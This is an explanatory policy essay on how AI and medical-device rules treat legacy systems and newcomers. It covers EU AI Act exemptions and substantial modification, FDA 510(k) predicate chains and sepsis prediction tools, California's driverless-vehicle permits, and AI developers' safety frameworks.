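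*Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, argues that the tests differ because the exemption depends specifically on the original design. The article does not address Recital 177, which is hard to reconcile with that view. But because the assessment is missing, regulators cannot use the ordinary definition as it stands.

Taken literally, the definition supports two opposite conclusions about an exempt tool. There was no conformity assessment in which the provider could have planned changes, so every later change is unplanned and the exemption is easy to lose. But the tool never had to comply with the requirements, so its provider can argue that no change could affect its compliance. On that reading, the exemption is almost impossible to lose, at least through technical changes. Legislators can hardly have intended either result. It would be more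 sensible to ask whether the change would have mattered if the requirements had applied from the start, though the Act does not provide for this test.

That comparison requires a record of the old design. SRD Rechtsanwälte advise companies to make one before the cut-off date, covering the categories of data, typical inputs and outputs, decision thresholds, business purposes, training methods and some anonymised sample inputs. This is good advice for a company that wants to defend its exemption, but a company that expects to lose the argument has less reason to keep such a record, because the Act does not require exempt providers to keep technical documentation. An authority that suspects a significant change may then have nothing to compare the current tool with.

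The EU has faced the same problem with medical devices. When it introduced stricter rules for them, it let manufacturers keep selling many devices certified under the old directives, provided they did not significantly change the design or purpose. Its Medical Device Coordination Group then published guidance on which changes were significant, with a flowchart and examples of software updates that were significant and others that were not. Schnurr recommends this guidance as a model for the AI Act. It suits exempt systems particularly well because it was written for existing products, although those devices, unlike exempt AI systems, had an old certificate to serve as a baseline.

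### One hiring tool, five updates

The two hiring tools from the earlier comparison show how much the missing assessment matters. The January tool went on sale after the cut-off date and has a conformity assessment. The November tool has the same design but is exempt. Suppose that in late 2028 both receive the updates in the table, several of which come from Schnurr's examples.

| Update | January tool, with a conformity assessment | November tool, exempt |
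|---|---|---|
| The provider fixes a bug that made the program crash on some file types | Same system | Same system; the exemption continues |
| The provider retrains the tool on the past year's applicants | Same system if the provider planned the retraining and the results stay within its limits; otherwise **unclear** | **Unclear**; there is no plan to compare it with |
| The provider replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer one | Probably a new system, unless the first assessment covered the replacement | Probably a significant change, but **unclear** if the tool behaves much as before |
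| The provider adds a feature that scores applicants' recorded videos | Almost certainly a new system, unless the first assessment covered the feature | Almost certainly a significant change; the exemption ends |
| An employer also uses the tool to choose staff for promotion | New system, for which the employer becomes the provider | **Unclear** if the design stays the same |

Some bug fixes are harder to classify than the one in the table. For example, the tool might have been counting parental leave as a gap in employment. The provider would call correcting this a repair, but the correction changes who gets an interview. Under the Blue Guide it is probably still maintenance, because it reduces the risk of discrimination. A cautious provider would record the effect on men's and women's scores before releasing the fix.

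Retraining is the most common difficult case. New applicants may differ from old ones, so retraining can make the tool more accurate overall but less accurate for a particular group. Schnurr mentions this possibility but does not say how large the shift must be for the system to count as new. A drop of half a percentage point for applicants over 50 is probably acceptable and a drop of 20 points is surely not, but the Act sets no threshold between the two. An employer that retrains the tool itself and changes it too much becomes the provider, perhaps without realising it.

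Replacing a tool's language model can change its behaviour far more than annual retraining does. The new model may weigh work experience differently, misread other kinds of CV or respond differently to instructions. Schnurr assumes in his example that the replacement significantly affects accuracy, but he still treats whether the system counts as new as depending on what the provider anticipated. The hiring company may also have no say in the replacement. If its tool sends each CV to a language model on another company's servers, that company might replace the model overnight. Neither Article 3(23) nor Article 111 specifies who has to make a change for it to count, so a provider could lose its exemption because of a supplier's update.

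The video feature is easier to classify than a smaller change to scoring, because it uses a new kind of data to make a new kind of judgement. Many tools let employers adjust the weight given to qualifications or experience and the score an applicant needs to make the shortlist. Schnurr notes that such adjustments can change a tool's risks even when its code and training data stay the same. The provider of the January tool can deal with most of this by assessing the full range of settings before the first sale.

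The Act lists promotion and recruitment as separate high-risk uses. Schnurr thinks that a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial, which would make the change to the January tool substantial. He is less sure about an expansion within a single listed use, such as when an employer that bought the tool to hire shop assistants also starts using it to hire managers. An employer could upload its employees' records to the November tool without altering the design. Article 111 by itself suggests that the exemption would survive this, but Recital 177 suggests that it would not. If the exemption ends, it would presumably end only for that employer, since the provider's other customers still use the tool as intended.

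*Article 96* of the Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice, included them in its plans, and Schnurr reported in June 2026 that the Commission's AI Office was still developing them. He suggests lists of changes that do and do not count, along with numerical thresholds where feasible. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, already takes a similar approach to software updates, with a test of whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible. Lists would resolve many of the doubtful cases for the January tool. To help with the November tool, the guidelines would also have to specify what to compare an exempt system with.

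### General-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* start with who made the change. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for these models began.

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. The longest and most expensive is usually pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text or other data. Developers then train it further, for instance to follow instructions or write better code. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any later development by or on behalf of the original provider, whether before or after the model goes on the market, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

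If another company modifies the model, the Commission asks whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential to cause very large-scale harm. As an indicator it uses computing power. The company probably becomes the provider of a new model if

*C*ₘ > *C*ₒ / 3,

where *C*ₘ is the computing power it used for the modification and *C*ₒ is the computing power used to train the original. Both are measured in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations. BioDiritto, an Italian website on law and the life sciences, gives the substitutes for when nobody outside the original company knows or can estimate *C*ₒ. They are a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. According to Orrick, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it does not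 have to document how someone else built the original.

Suppose a company trained a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and first sold it in March 2025. In June 2026 the company trains it further, using another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and sells the result under a new name. This is still the same model, which was on the market before 2 August 2025, so the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply. If an unrelated company had done the same extra training, it would have passed the indicator of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would probably be the provider of a new model, with duties that applied immediately.

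This favours established developers, but only until August 2027, because further training does not postpone the deadline. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also notes that the provider's duties run from the start of pre-training through every later modification. After the deadline, the company must document the improvements even if the improved model is treated as the old one. The rule creates no exemption for a model first sold after August 2025, because the duties apply to that model throughout.

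More seriously, outsiders may struggle to tell which models qualify. A new pre-training run presumably produces a new model, since the lifecycle begins there, but a company can rename an old model or reuse an old name for a new one. The authorities would need the company's training records to verify that a model released in 2026 descends from one sold in early 2025. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which it can enforce the duties, so such disputes could arise in the year between then and the deadline.

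Computing power is also a rough guide to how much a model has changed. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reports that, according to the guidelines, few current modifications are likely to reach one third. It adds that its writers have seen organisations quickly change what openly available models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets. A company could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original computing power. The indicator is useful because a company can calculate it before starting, but the underlying question is whether the change is significant, and a modification well below one third might qualify. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a later Commission FAQ under which responsibility may also depend on who controls the resulting system.

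### The boundary between model and system

The test for general-purpose models and the test for high-risk systems can both apply to a product such as the hiring tool. Suppose the developer of the tool's language model trains the model further in 2028, and the new version ranks applicants quite differently. Under the Commission's guidelines it is still the same model, but the hiring tool may have become a new system because its accuracy has changed in a way its provider did not plan. To apply the right test, a company has to know whether it is changing the model, the rest of the system or both.

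The Act does not define "AI model" on its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that many other sources are no clearer. The researchers screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Most official definitions derive from work by the OECD and became more confusing with successive revisions.

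For AI based on neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Retraining the hiring tool changes its model, but a new shortlist threshold or different written instructions to the language model change only the rest of the system.

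Courts and regulators have already had to make this distinction. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the underlying model, because it found that parts of the system they had built around the model drew out the obscene replies. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained embedded in the model. The regulator had accepted a change to the system that may have left the cause of its complaint in place.

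These definitions make it easier to say where a change took place, but not whether it was significant. Rewriting one line of a language model's instructions can change the shortlist more than a year of retraining would. Schnurr includes revised instructions among the changes that may unlock new capabilities. The proposed definitions also apply only to neural networks, while some older hiring and welfare systems use fixed rules or simpler statistics.

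### When two systems are the same

Ferrario applies a philosophical theory of identity to the AI Act. He separates the question of whether one system stays the same over time from whether two systems are the same at a given moment. He argues that the Act's concept of substantial modification provides an answer to the first question, but that the Act provides no answer to the second for the sensitive uses it lists, such as hiring.

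Ferrario identifies an AI system by three features. The first is its function, such as ranking job applicants. The second is its "trustworthiness profile", the requirements it has to meet to work properly, for instance on accuracy, fairness and explanation. The third is its "trustworthiness level", a measure of how well it meets those requirements at a particular time. A system stays the same as long as all three do, and two systems are the same if all three match.

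One of Ferrario's examples is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it nightly for about a month, adds fairness rules for older patients and changes how it explains its decisions. Hospital engineers also make changes. The provider insists it is the same system because its accuracy has stayed stable, but many doctors disagree. Unless the provider had planned for these changes, the doctors are probably right by Ferrario's criteria, because the new fairness rules and explanations alter the profile.

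His point about two systems at the same moment matters for exemptions because, under recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus, one early sale can exempt later copies of the same "type and model". Providers often set up software differently for each customer, and resellers may market it under other names. If a company sold a basic version in November 2027 and sells a version with different settings in 2029, somebody has to decide whether they are the same type. They could at least use Ferrario's criteria and check whether the two versions have the same purpose, the same requirements and similar results.

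To make the criteria usable, Ferrario wants providers to state a system's purpose precisely enough to test, and to report trustworthiness in a standard format. He also proposes combining the separate measurements into a few overall levels, somewhat like car safety star ratings. A drop to a lower level would prompt a new assessment, but small fluctuations within a level would not.

Because the framework combines measurements, a hiring tool that became more accurate but less fair could stay on the same level, even though the Act sets separate requirements for accuracy and for data that may lead to discrimination. The criteria also require the level to stay the same, so on a literal reading a large improvement would make a system new, just as a decline would. Ferrario lets the people who design each system choose the measurements and their weights, as long as they explain their choices. He offers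 the framework as a way of thinking about audits rather than a tested procedure. The framework also relies on records from the conformity assessment, which exempt systems do not have.

### Updates that users cannot see

An update can mislead the people who rely on a system even when the law still treats it as the same system. Ferrario and Hatherley call this problem update opacity, which occurs when users cannot tell why a system now gives a different answer to the same input.

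They give the example of a hospital system that advises doctors on whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre or wait. After eight months of use, the provider retrains it because the hospital's scanners have new firmware. Its overall performance improves slightly and the update is well within what the provider planned, so the Act requires no new assessment. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, so what doctors had learned about when to trust it is partly out of date. If a doctor who doesn't know about the change makes a bad decision four days later, the provider can show that it complied with the law and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that anyone told the doctor about the change.

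Ferrario and Hatherley do not want providers to announce every update, because busy doctors would stop reading the announcements. They propose a threshold. Let **m**(*t*₀) be the system's measurements when the hospital first installed it, and **m**(*t*) its measurements after an update. The provider should tell users about the update if

Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*t*)) > *ε*,

where Δ measures the difference between the two sets of measurements and *ε* is a limit chosen for that system. The simplest version of Δ adds up the changes, ignoring whether each is an increase or a decrease. The limit has to be tighter than the one that would trigger a new conformity assessment, so that users hear about changes that the law permits.

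Suppose, using invented figures, that retraining the hiring tool raises its accuracy from 0.90 to 0.91 and lowers the share of applicants over 50 whom it shortlists from 0.20 to 0.14. The difference is 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.07. If the limit is 0.05, the provider must tell employers. If the provider had measured only accuracy, the difference would be 0.01 and it would not have to tell them.

The proposal therefore depends heavily on what the provider chooses to measure. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can settle which measurements and limits are right, and they want providers to document their reasons so that others can challenge them. They also suggest giving different people different amounts of detail, so a doctor might see a one-line notice on the screen where she makes the decision, while an auditor gets the full record. They have not yet tested whether such notices help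 people use a changing system well.

The Act does not require this kind of notice, but the provider of an assessed system must monitor its performance and keep records that someone could use to reconstruct a change. The provider of an exempt hiring tool has neither duty. If it retrains the tool every month and each change is too small to end the exemption, employers may be unable to find out that the tool has begun to reject people it would once have shortlisted.

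## How regulators review newcomers and incumbents

A law can cover both old and new products and still be much easier on the old ones. Huber distinguishes between screening new products and setting standards for old ones, and this distinction matters for hospital software and self-driving cars even where no cut-off date exempts older products.

### The burden of proof before and after entry

Let *q* be the chance, on the evidence so far, that a product is unacceptably dangerous. The regulator licenses a new product only if *q* is below some limit *a*, and she can remove an old one only if *q* is above a higher limit *b*. If

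*a* < *q* < *b*,

the product stays out if it is new and stays in if it is old. Suppose, with invented figures, that *a* is 10 percent and *b* is 60 percent. The regulator must then refuse a new scan reader that has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, but she cannot remove an identical one that hospitals already use.

More evidence would settle the matter, but the newcomer has a much stronger reason than the incumbent to gather it, because it cannot sell anything until it has run its tests. An incumbent that tests its product gains little from a good result and risks giving the regulator the proof she lacks. Unless customers insist on tests, evidence on an established product tends to come from outsiders, such as researchers at a hospital that uses it, and may take years to arrive.

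Delay can harm patients as well as the newcomer. If the new scan reader is better than the old one, patients have to rely on the worse one until the review ends.

One reasonable argument for treating existing products differently from new ones is that existing products have a track record, and removing them disrupts people who depend on them. But a track record is more informative for a boiler, whose explosions everyone notices, than for software whose mistakes look like ordinary bad luck. A rejected job applicant cannot tell whether a program misjudged her, and a patient's family may never learn that a program failed to raise an alarm. Ten years of use without a scandal is therefore weak evidence that such software is reliable, unless someone has been counting its errors.

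### The 510(k) route for medical devices

The main American route to market for new medical devices grew out of grandfathering. When Congress introduced general pre-market review of devices in 1976, it let companies clear a new device by showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Regulators call the older device the predicate and the procedure 510(k), after a section of the law. The FDA's clearance letters, including those for AI software, still refer to devices sold before 28 May 1976.

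The company first chooses a predicate. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that this choice determines the new device's classification, any special requirements for that type of device, and the safety and effectiveness information needed to judge whether the two devices are equivalent. The company then compares the devices' intended uses and technology, but it does not have to show in a trial that patients do better. If the technology differs, the company has to show that the differences do not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness.

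If there is no suitable predicate, the company can use the De Novo procedure. The FDA then judges the device on its own evidence and sets requirements for every later device of the same type. Those later devices can cite the first one as their predicate. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that in 2024 the median review took 372 days by De Novo and 151 days by 510(k). Some of that gap exists because an unfamiliar device takes longer to examine, but the gap gives a company with an unusual product a reason to present it as a variation on a familiar one.

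Because a newly cleared device can become a predicate, the comparisons form chains. Suppose device A finds tumours in lung scans. Device B does the same with a different scanner, device C adds a second disease, and device D replaces the algorithm. Each step may be small, but device D may have little in common with device A. Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, calls this "daisy-chaining" and notes that it can quickly become hard to tell why the FDA considered a particular device equivalent. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a 2026 article, adds that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain. If nobody tested device A properly, showing that device B matches it proves little about device B.

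### What studies of AI-enabled devices found

Almarie and colleagues examined all 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, of which 159 (94.6 percent) went through 510(k) and nine through De Novo. They identified the main predicate for 155 of the 510(k) devices. The oldest predicate dated from 2006, but the median one had been on the market for only 2.2 years, so most companies were comparing their devices with recent ones. About a third of the predicates (50 out of 141) did not use machine learning.

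Of those 141 predicates, 137 had also gone through 510(k), which may be the more important finding. Nearly every comparison was therefore with a device that the FDA had cleared by an earlier comparison. With around two years between a device and its predicate, a chain of these comparisons can grow by four or five devices in a decade.

Some devices also differ more from their predicates than others do. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* looked at devices for intensive care, 24 of which had American clearance through 510(k). They typically differed from their predicates in modest ways, such as using more data from the patient's record, but three of the devices in the study had predicates meant for different conditions, parts of the body and kinds of image.

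Public summaries often contain little about clinical testing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023. Only 368 of the summaries, or 53 percent, described a study, and only six of those studies were randomised trials. Where the summary gave a sample size, the median was 300. Among the 2024 devices, Almarie and colleagues found that 49 summaries, or 29 percent, reported both sensitivity (the share of sick people the device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy). A company may have given the FDA results that the summary leaves out, but a hospital that has only the summary cannot use those results to choose between products.

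Gaps in clinical validation seem to matter once a device is in use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 percent) a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 79 (43.4 percent) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and year of clearance.

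Two other studies had similar results. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reported a lower recall rate, 43 of 903 devices (4.8 percent), but the median recall also came early, 1.2 years after authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly linked to recall risk.

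The early dates of the recalls suggest that ordinary use quickly exposed faults the review had missed. The evidence doesn't prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls, because a company that skips a clinical study may be careless in other ways too. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data.

A recall does not usually take a product off the market for good, since the company can often correct the fault. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* found few formal withdrawals. But corrections can be slow. In Lee and colleagues' data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. These figures leave out undiscovered faults and any faults in software that never went through the FDA. Hospitals have used a good deal of that software to watch for sepsis.

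### Sepsis prediction with and without federal review

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill within days. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk from the medical record and alerts staff when the risk is high.

Epic Systems, which makes medical record software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites several outside evaluations that found the model poor at predicting which patients would develop sepsis. The earliest appeared in 2021. Hospitals had not waited for an outside evaluation before adopting the model, and no regulator had required one.

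Researchers usually measure such models by the area under the curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version scored between 0.47 and 0.83 in outside evaluations, so a hospital could not have known in advance where in that range its own result would fall.

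One reason for the variation is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already thought. To test for this, researchers at the University of Michigan used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests. The model was then no more accurate than a coin toss, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

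Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression model with fixed weights and the second as one that hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits in four large health systems, 3.3 percent of which involved sepsis. The second version triggered the alerts while the first ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

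The new version did better at every site and on every measure. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With both set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old one. The new version still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

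The results may somewhat overstate the new version's performance. Doctors saw its alerts and may have ordered more tests because of them, and the study counted a case as sepsis only if the patient received cultures and antibiotics. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, which another hospital might not do. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. But the comparison is much better evidence than hospitals had in 2018. It appeared more than three years after the second version came out, and Epic reported in August 2025 that over 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

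Prenosis, based in Chicago, was one of two smaller companies that took their sepsis software through the FDA. It had to use the De Novo pathway for its Sepsis ImmunoScore because there was no suitable predicate. The FDA received the application on 5 May 2023 and granted it on 2 April 2024. MedTech Dive reported that this was the first sepsis tool the agency had authorised, although hospitals were already using others without review. The *Sepsis ImmunoScore* page on Innolitics, a third-party database, lists a validation study of 746 patients and an AUROC of 0.81.

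In its order on ImmunoScore, the FDA (2024) set requirements for any later tool of the same type. The manufacturer must test the tool on representative patients whose data it did not use for training, and report results for different groups. The labelling must describe situations in which the tool may perform less well. After the sale, the manufacturer must keep checking performance in hospitals and tell users what it finds. These requirements should prevent the worst effects of a long chain of predicates, because each new sepsis tool needs its own clinical evidence as well as a comparison with a predicate.

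Bayesian Health was next, with a 510(k) application that named ImmunoScore as the predicate. ImmunoScore makes a single prediction from up to 22 inputs, for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Bayesian's tool uses 115 inputs and monitors all adult patients continuously. The FDA (2026) accepted that these differences did not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness.

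Bayesian tested its tool on 7,732 hospital visits. The plan required the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity to be entirely above 80 percent. The tool missed this target because it detected 185 of 233 sepsis cases, or 79.4 percent, with an interval from 74.2 to 84.6 percent. It passed the matching test for patients without sepsis, correctly leaving 89.5 percent of them unflagged. The FDA still cleared the tool based on all the evidence, including how individual alerts performed.

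That decision may have been sensible, since a tool that misses by a few points can still be useful, but it shows that the burden of proof on a newcomer can be lighter than it looks. FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), shows that the agency received the application on 6 March 2025 and decided on 30 April 2026. This took 420 days, almost three times the 2024 median for 510(k) and longer than the 333 days Prenosis waited as the first applicant.

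MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) describes Bayesian's tool as the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance. By then, hospitals had been using Epic's model, which recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes, for about eight years. Several health systems were also using Bayesian's tool before it was cleared.

| Matter | Epic Sepsis Model, first version | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's tool |
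|---|---|---|---|
| Release or authorisation | Epic released it in 2018 | The FDA authorised it in 2024 | The FDA cleared it in 2026, after some hospitals had adopted it |
| Length of FDA review | No known review | 333 days | 420 days |
| Source of the main clinical evidence | University and hospital researchers, from 2021 | The manufacturer's study | The manufacturer's study, which missed one of its targets |
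| Monitoring after sale | Left largely to Epic and each hospital | The manufacturer must do it | The manufacturer must do it |

Review lets a hospital read what the manufacturer tested, on whom and with what result, and it requires somebody to keep checking the tool. These benefits are clearer than any gain in accuracy, which the table does not show. In Bayesian's study, about one in five flagged visits involved sepsis, which is within the range for Epic's second version, though the two studies defined and counted cases differently.

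Bayesian's founder, Suchi Saria, told MedCity News that any AI tool affecting patient care should face this level of scrutiny. She has a commercial interest in saying so, since her company has already paid to go through it. A hospital could reasonably reply that years of review are a poor use of money for a tool that only reminds doctors to look at a patient. Whether that reply holds depends on how much doctors rely on the alerts and how many other warnings compete for their attention.

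### The guidance on decision-support software

No statute exempts old sepsis software because of its age. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information about patients or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
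- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

Sepsis alarms are unlikely to meet the last two criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the example of software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alert staff. It classes this software as a device because the software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. A doctor with minutes to act is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning behind an alarm.

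According to MedTech Dive, the FDA said in 2022 that software giving a risk score for a condition should count as a device. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes critics who thought the 2022 guidance went beyond the statute and held back innovation. The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The change can help software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but not sepsis alarms or software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

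Epic's model appears to fit the FDA's sepsis example, and the four conditions apply to both old and new software. But the guidance is not binding, so publishing it does not remove any software from hospitals. To do that, the FDA would have to act against a particular product, and the company could argue that its software meets the statutory conditions. The FDA would also have to consider what hundreds of hospitals would use in the meantime. A newcomer that reads the same guidance and wants to avoid legal trouble will apply for clearance before selling its software.

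### Driver assistance and driverless services

California similarly requires a special permit for driverless services but not for driver-assistance systems, though the technology may be closely related. A driver-assistance system can steer, brake and change lanes, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary, while a driverless service has nobody at the wheel.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the stages. A company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to operate commercially. In each testing phase, a company's cars must complete a combined 50,000 miles, and its heavy trucks a combined 500,000. The company must also prepare a safety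 case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

Companies that operate driverless vehicles also have continuing duties. They must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message, and report system failures and hard braking. The police can issue a notice to a company when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law, and the department can restrict a fleet's size or where it drives. The new rules do not change the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis, according to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

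A carmaker that sells driver assistance needs none of these permits, because California does not treat a car as autonomous if a person must supervise it. It does not need federal approval before sale either. The carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration generally has to establish that cars are defective or breach those standards before it can order a recall.

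Carmakers can also extend driver assistance after the sale by sending new software. A car that could only keep its lane on a motorway when it was bought may later handle city junctions and traffic lights. If a carmaker sends such an update to 100,000 cars and each uses it for five miles a day, the system covers 500,000 miles on the first day, ten times what a driverless newcomer has to complete in a testing phase.

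The mileage requirement is not very demanding, however. A company with 25 test cars, each driving 100 miles a day, could complete a phase's 50,000 miles in 20 days. Driving that far without incident is also weak evidence about the risk of deaths, since Americans drive tens of millions of miles for each road death. The safety case probably matters more, because the company has to explain why the vehicle is safe in situations it has not met during testing.

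The best reason to treat the two kinds of car differently is that one has a driver who can correct the system's mistakes. She is an effective safeguard when the system makes mistakes often enough to keep her alert. As updates improve the system, she has less to do and may stop watching, so the safeguard can weaken just as the software takes on harder roads. The permit rules do not account for this gradual change because they depend on whether the car still requires a supervising driver, however little she does.

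Officials regulate driver-assistance systems when the cars are already on the road. California's regulator challenged Tesla over its marketing of Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, but Tesla avoided a halt to its sales, according to a headline in Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). A driverless car company must satisfy the same regulator before it can start operating.

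### AI developers' own safety frameworks

The largest AI developers also review their own models. They publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions they will take if a model has them. These frameworks mostly require a full set of tests for a new model or a large increase in ability. A developer can keep an unchanged older model available based on tests from its release.

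Those tests can go out of date even when the model does not change, because users discover better ways to prompt it and other companies connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of October 2024, partly dealt with this. It called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. The second condition allowed for advances in a developer's knowledge of how to draw out a model's abilities, even without a new model. But it set a time for testing Anthropic's most capable models, and did not commit the company to re-testing every older model still on sale.

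Legislators have largely accepted the emphasis on releases, as California did in SB 53. A developer could reasonably argue that its testers should focus on its newest model because that model is the most dangerous. This is persuasive if the old model is weaker in every relevant respect and has equally good safeguards. It is less persuasive if the developer has since found a way around the old model's safeguards, or if many customers still depend on that model. A short test of the old model for known weaknesses would take far less work than repeating the whole assessment, and the developer can run it without taking the model off the market.

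### Rules that weigh more on incumbents

Some rules are harder on established companies than on newcomers. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the largest models, and the EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A start-up with a modest model avoids most of these duties, while the best-known companies have to publish frameworks and report incidents. The AI Act also lets small companies provide simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems and sets lower caps on their fines.

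A size threshold does not always favour newcomers. If it is based on the computing power used to train a model, a new company trying to compete with the leaders crosses it with its first large model. The company then has to meet the same duties as the leaders, with fewer staff and no earlier paperwork to adapt. The threshold exempts companies that stay small, which may be safer for the public but does little for competition among the leading companies.

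Large companies may also attract more attention from regulators and customers. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the AI devices in their study but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls and nearly 99 percent of the recalled units. They suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too quickly. The companies may also have more customers, who find and report more faults. Differences in clinical validation give the first explanation some support. Among recalled devices, 40 percent of those from private companies had no reported clinical validation, compared with 78 percent from established public companies and 97 percent from smaller public ones. But the researchers did not measure how closely the companies were supervised, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

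With its clearance, Bayesian took on duties to keep records of design changes, report harmful events and follow its monitoring plan. A company whose older product was never reviewed may have no such duties in practice, so a competitor that applied for permission can end up more closely supervised than the incumbent.

Fixed costs usually help the incumbent. Suppose preparing the evidence for a review costs $2 million, whatever the company's size. A supplier with 500 hospital customers can recover this by charging each one $4,000. A newcomer with ten customers would have to charge each one $200,000, or find investors willing to wait. Relief for small firms reduces the difference if it covers the main expense. When that expense is a clinical study, shorter forms do not help much, because the number of patients needed for a reliable result does not depend on the company's size.

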